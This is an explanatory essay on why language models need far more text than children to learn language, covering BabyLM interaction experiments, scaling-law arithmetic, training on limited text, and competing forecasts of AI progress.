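A model trained on transcripts of conversations doesn't take part in them. Frank pointed out that developers train newer models on human feedback, and thought this "interaction training" was probably why ChatGPT responds appropriately in conversation. OpenAI's 2022 results support him, since people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained without it. But both models had been pretrained on a huge amount of text. Feedback changed how the smaller model used the language it had already learned, so the results don't show that feedback lets a model learn language from less text.

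The BabyLM challenge added an interaction track in 2025, in which a small model can learn from the responses of other models. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers, then tried two kinds of feedback:

- In preference training, the model saw something a caregiver had said, followed by the child's real reply and a random one, and learned to favour the real reply.
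- In reward training, the model wrote its own reply and received a score. The researchers tried four scoring methods, all relying on a larger language model, such as comparing the reply with one the larger model wrote.

The table compares the results with the organisers' interaction baseline, which was trained on the more varied BabyLM text. In the reply test, a model has to pick a child's real reply over an unrelated one of the same length.

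| Model | BLiMP (grammar) | Zorro (simpler grammar) | Choosing the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 72.2% | 77.7% | 58.1% |
| Dialogue only | 56.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Dialogue, then preference training | 55.6% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| Dialogue, then reward training | 55.1–56.4% | 62.5–65.2% | 60.6–63.7% |

Preference training made the model better at choosing replies, which it was trained to do, but did not improve its grammar. Reward training improved neither. Padovani and colleagues describe their work as a pilot without an extensive search for good training settings, so a better-tuned version might do more.

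Most of the other experiments they review also found little benefit from interaction. In one, a model earned a reward when a second model could answer a question from its summary of a passage. In another, it earned a reward for avoiding sentences that would make a parent ask for clarification. Both rewards changed what the model wrote, but the first brought no gain on language tests and the second had mixed or no effects on grammar. In a third experiment, a small model that alternated ordinary training with corrections from a more advanced model learned words better than with ordinary training alone. Interaction might therefore reduce the data needed to learn vocabulary, although some of the gain may come from the more advanced model's extra training.

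Lisa Pearl, a linguist who builds models of language acquisition, has questioned whether social interaction should help a language model at all. She argues that social settings help children absorb what they hear, while language models already absorb their data easily. She adds that nobody can be sure until researchers understand why social input helps children.

Recent work on infants fits her account. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the UK and Singapore suggesting that eye contact helps babies decide which words are worth learning. But gaze could also reduce the data babies need by showing which object a word refers to. Lin's models lacked this information, and text-only experiments like Padovani's can't test whether it helps.

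### Choosing what to learn

Children also influence what they experience by pointing, asking questions and dropping things to see what happens. A 2025 framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues makes this central to explaining language acquisition. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* summarises acquisition as an active process that keeps changing as the child develops. *Brains over Bots*, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' announcement, says a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate of language input, that is about a trillion words, so the figure restates the data gap without testing any explanation for it.

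In active learning, a learner chooses its own examples, which can greatly reduce the data it needs for some problems. Suppose a child wants to know how far she can tilt a tray before a toy slides off, and the tray has 1,000 possible positions. She needs about 10 attempts if she always tries the middle of the remaining range, but several hundred if she tries positions at random.

In other problems, choosing the data hardly helps. The learner in the earlier example needed five well-chosen sentences to identify the right grammar rule out of 20. With random sentences, the learner would need five or six on average, because each one eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules.

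The writer Gwern Branwen, among others, doubts that active learning explains much of the gap, and there are good reasons to doubt it for language. Children can ask what something is called, but they don't choose most of the sentences they hear. The Tseltal infants who learned greetings by overhearing them had little control over their input. A student working through an assigned textbook also has little control, and she still learns from far fewer examples than a model needs.

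## What the gap implies for forecasts based on scaling

Frank ended his article by warning that developers of ever larger models could run out of high-quality text. The alternative, he wrote, is to get more out of existing text by making models learn in a more humanlike way. He didn't predict how far either approach would take AI. Others have used the data gap to argue that progress will stall, or that it could suddenly speed up.

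### The supply of text

People write new text far more slowly than companies add computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining computation quadruples each year. Developers who split the extra computation evenly between larger models and more text need about twice as much text each year. A developer who started with Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025 would need 288 trillion by 2028. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and expected developers to exhaust them between 2026 and 2032.

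The best models may not be growing that fast, though. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the standard recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Qwen3 used.

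Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating a text up to four times helps almost as much as adding the same amount of new text. Companies also train on text that other models write. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, call the value of this synthetic text a crucial open question, but have no particular reason to think the gains are limited. In contrast, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges that limited text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs.

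### Could larger models close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, so a company short of text could build a bigger model instead. A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much text this would save. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022 and fitted a formula to the results, now named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The original fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

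Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a fixed amount of compute is best used when 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more data. That happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. At this compute-optimal point, the size term, A/N^α, is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term, B/D^β.

An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. It therefore needs (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data, or about 8.5 times less. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their exponents (α = 0.35 and β = 0.37) give a factor of about 7.

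Dwarkesh Patel uses this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rounding the saving to tenfold, and concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Frank's smallest estimate of the gap was more than 1,000-fold, so a saving of less than tenfold leaves most of it unexplained.

However, the calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, and companies now rarely build one. They train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the standard recommendation. At that ratio, the size term is about 3.4 times the data term, and the same formula gives a saving in text of about 200 times (160 with the corrected fit). This is a much larger part of the gap than Patel allows, although much of it only reverses the choice to use more text instead of more parameters.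 Even after this saving, a model that started with 36 trillion tokens would need over 300 times as many words as a literate adult receives.

None of these figures is reliable at human scale. Hoffmann's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, while a literate adult's 400 million words come to about 530 million tokens. The formula also has separate terms for size and data, which means that an extra token helps a large model no more than a small one. That assumption worked for the models Hoffmann's team trained, but nobody has checked it for a vastly larger model with very little data.

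People may need little data because their brains are so large. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 20 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel attributes to leading models. That is around 190,000 connections for every token of language a literate adult has received. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many parameters one connection is worth. The explanation is also hard to test on people. Children who lose half their brain early in life can develop surprisingly well, but half a brain still has about ten times as many connections as those models have parameters.

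### Training on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues tested how much a model can improve with unlimited computation but limited text. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a child hears by age twelve and a half at Frank's upper rate. Simply enlarging the model and repeating the text soon made the results worse, because the model began to memorise its training data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

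Two changes fixed this. The researchers strengthened weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated that the loss would fall from 3.75 to 3.17, a level the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. The best combination they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much data.

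When the experiment was repeated with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell at nearly the same rate under the old and new methods as data was added. The new methods should therefore need about one-fifth as much data however much text there is. That fivefold saving would close about 0.7 orders of magnitude of the four to six that separate children from language models.

The data savings can be larger for models that have already been pretrained. When the researchers trained a pretrained Llama model further on mathematical text, eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens of this text scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. Some of this gain came from better training settings, since the 73-billion-token model kept the settings of an earlier study.

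Yang and colleagues (2025) used a fixed collection of text to train a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then added its output to the training text. With models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have given.

Gwern Branwen proposes something much more extreme in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He would train a model of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully filtered words. The training would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, switch to a general rule that also works on new examples. Branwen hopes that large steps would push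 a huge model to make the same switch. He suggests starting with arithmetic, where it's easy to check whether a model has learned the real procedure.

Nobody has tried this at scale, so it's still a hypothesis about the gap. Kim's results give it some support, since very large models improved on little data once the researchers discouraged memorising. But the improvement was approaching a limit, with no sign of a sudden switch.

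### Rival forecasts

Patel thinks AI has improved mainly through more and better data, with little clear progress in sample efficiency. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. In this stage of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Patel and Han tested part of this claim by training small models with combinations of public text collections and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Even if the whole factor of 3.7 were a saving in data, four orders of magnitude would take about 40 years at that pace. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that the main benefit of model research was to make large training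 runs possible.

Patel expects models that learn inefficiently to still be very valuable for common tasks, and he doesn't conclude that AI will stall. A person who had to study every public program before writing one would never be worth training, but a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses. He is more doubtful about jobs where unfamiliar problems keep coming up, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

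Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks much better algorithms remain to be found. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level ability. His case rests mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and the data gap is only a small part of it. He also points out that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train on 18 years' worth of virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive in 30 hours. Yarrow Bouchard agrees that something fundamental is missing, but infers that human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to supply what is missing.

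The gap is not enough to choose between these two forecasts. It shows that a more efficient way of learning exists, at least in brains, but not how soon anyone will find it or how much computation it will need on a chip.

A common reply to both is that most of the gap has ordinary causes. Comparisons often set an experienced person against an untrained network. Companies have had little reason to use less text while it was cheap, and a network that steers a car has to be small enough for the car's computer. One training method that works well in games has the system learn to predict the results of its actions and then practise on its own predictions, but current language models lack it. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system trained this way, beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

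People who make this reply expect the gap to close through known methods that use more computation and less data. If they are right, governments could still restrict advanced AI by controlling access to chips, which would not work if a gaming card were enough.

The reply is convincing about driving and games, but the measured savings for language are still too small to close the gap. Better architectures reduced the data needed about tenfold on BabyLM's grammar tests, and Kim's methods saved about fivefold. Nobody has tested whether those savings multiply, but if they did, they would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Learning by prediction and practice might save much more, but it has mostly worked in games, where the rules are fixed and the score is clear.

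Forethought asks whether a shortage of data would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Its answer is that a shortage would slow the process but probably not double its length. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so they don't need ever more of it. The slowdown would come from two other problems:

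- Human experts can supply good examples only up to their own level. Beyond that, AI systems would have to construct better ones themselves.
- Models understand today's methods partly because people have written so much about them. When an AI system invents a new method, no such writing exists, and a model with poor sample efficiency would struggle to master it from a few papers.

Forethought then expects the AI researchers to find a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a person's. After that, data for most jobs would be easy to collect. For example, a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience.

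The weak point of these forecasts is that they extrapolate past gains in software efficiency, and Forethought concedes that better data may account for much of those gains. Patel and Han's results suggest that it does, at least for small models. If so, the trend is weak evidence of how quickly automated researchers would find a more efficient way for models to learn. They could still speed up work on data by trying many mixtures of text and keeping whichever trained the best model.

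### What models have achieved despite the gap

Models have improved greatly since Frank wrote, without learning language from anything like a child's input. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize.

This is strong evidence against any forecast that the gap would keep AI below expert level in every field. But mathematics is an especially favourable case. There is plenty of written mathematics to learn from, and a program can check many answers, so a model can train on a huge number of problems without a person marking them.

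Progress has been less dramatic where models get few attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures sped up around the time companies began using much more reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, kept improving at its old rate. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their training on such conditions, so the result may reflect the companies' priorities as much as a limit on what models can learn.

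Much of the recent improvement also came after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that scores of publicly downloadable models with equal pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a complete halt in pretraining progress would slow AI progress by about half.

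### Does the fall in pretraining loss show better sample efficiency?

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports these losses, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses them to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Under a formula like Chinchilla's, each further reduction should require a larger increase in scale than the last, so a speed-up of this size suggests that something besides steady growth in scale had changed.

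The improvement could have come from sample efficiency or from a sudden increase in scale. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That fits the observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small.

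More or better code in the training data would also lower the loss on this sample, without helping the model learn more from each token. To show a gain in sample efficiency, OpenAI would have to publish how many parameters and tokens each model used, or train models with its old and new methods on the same text.
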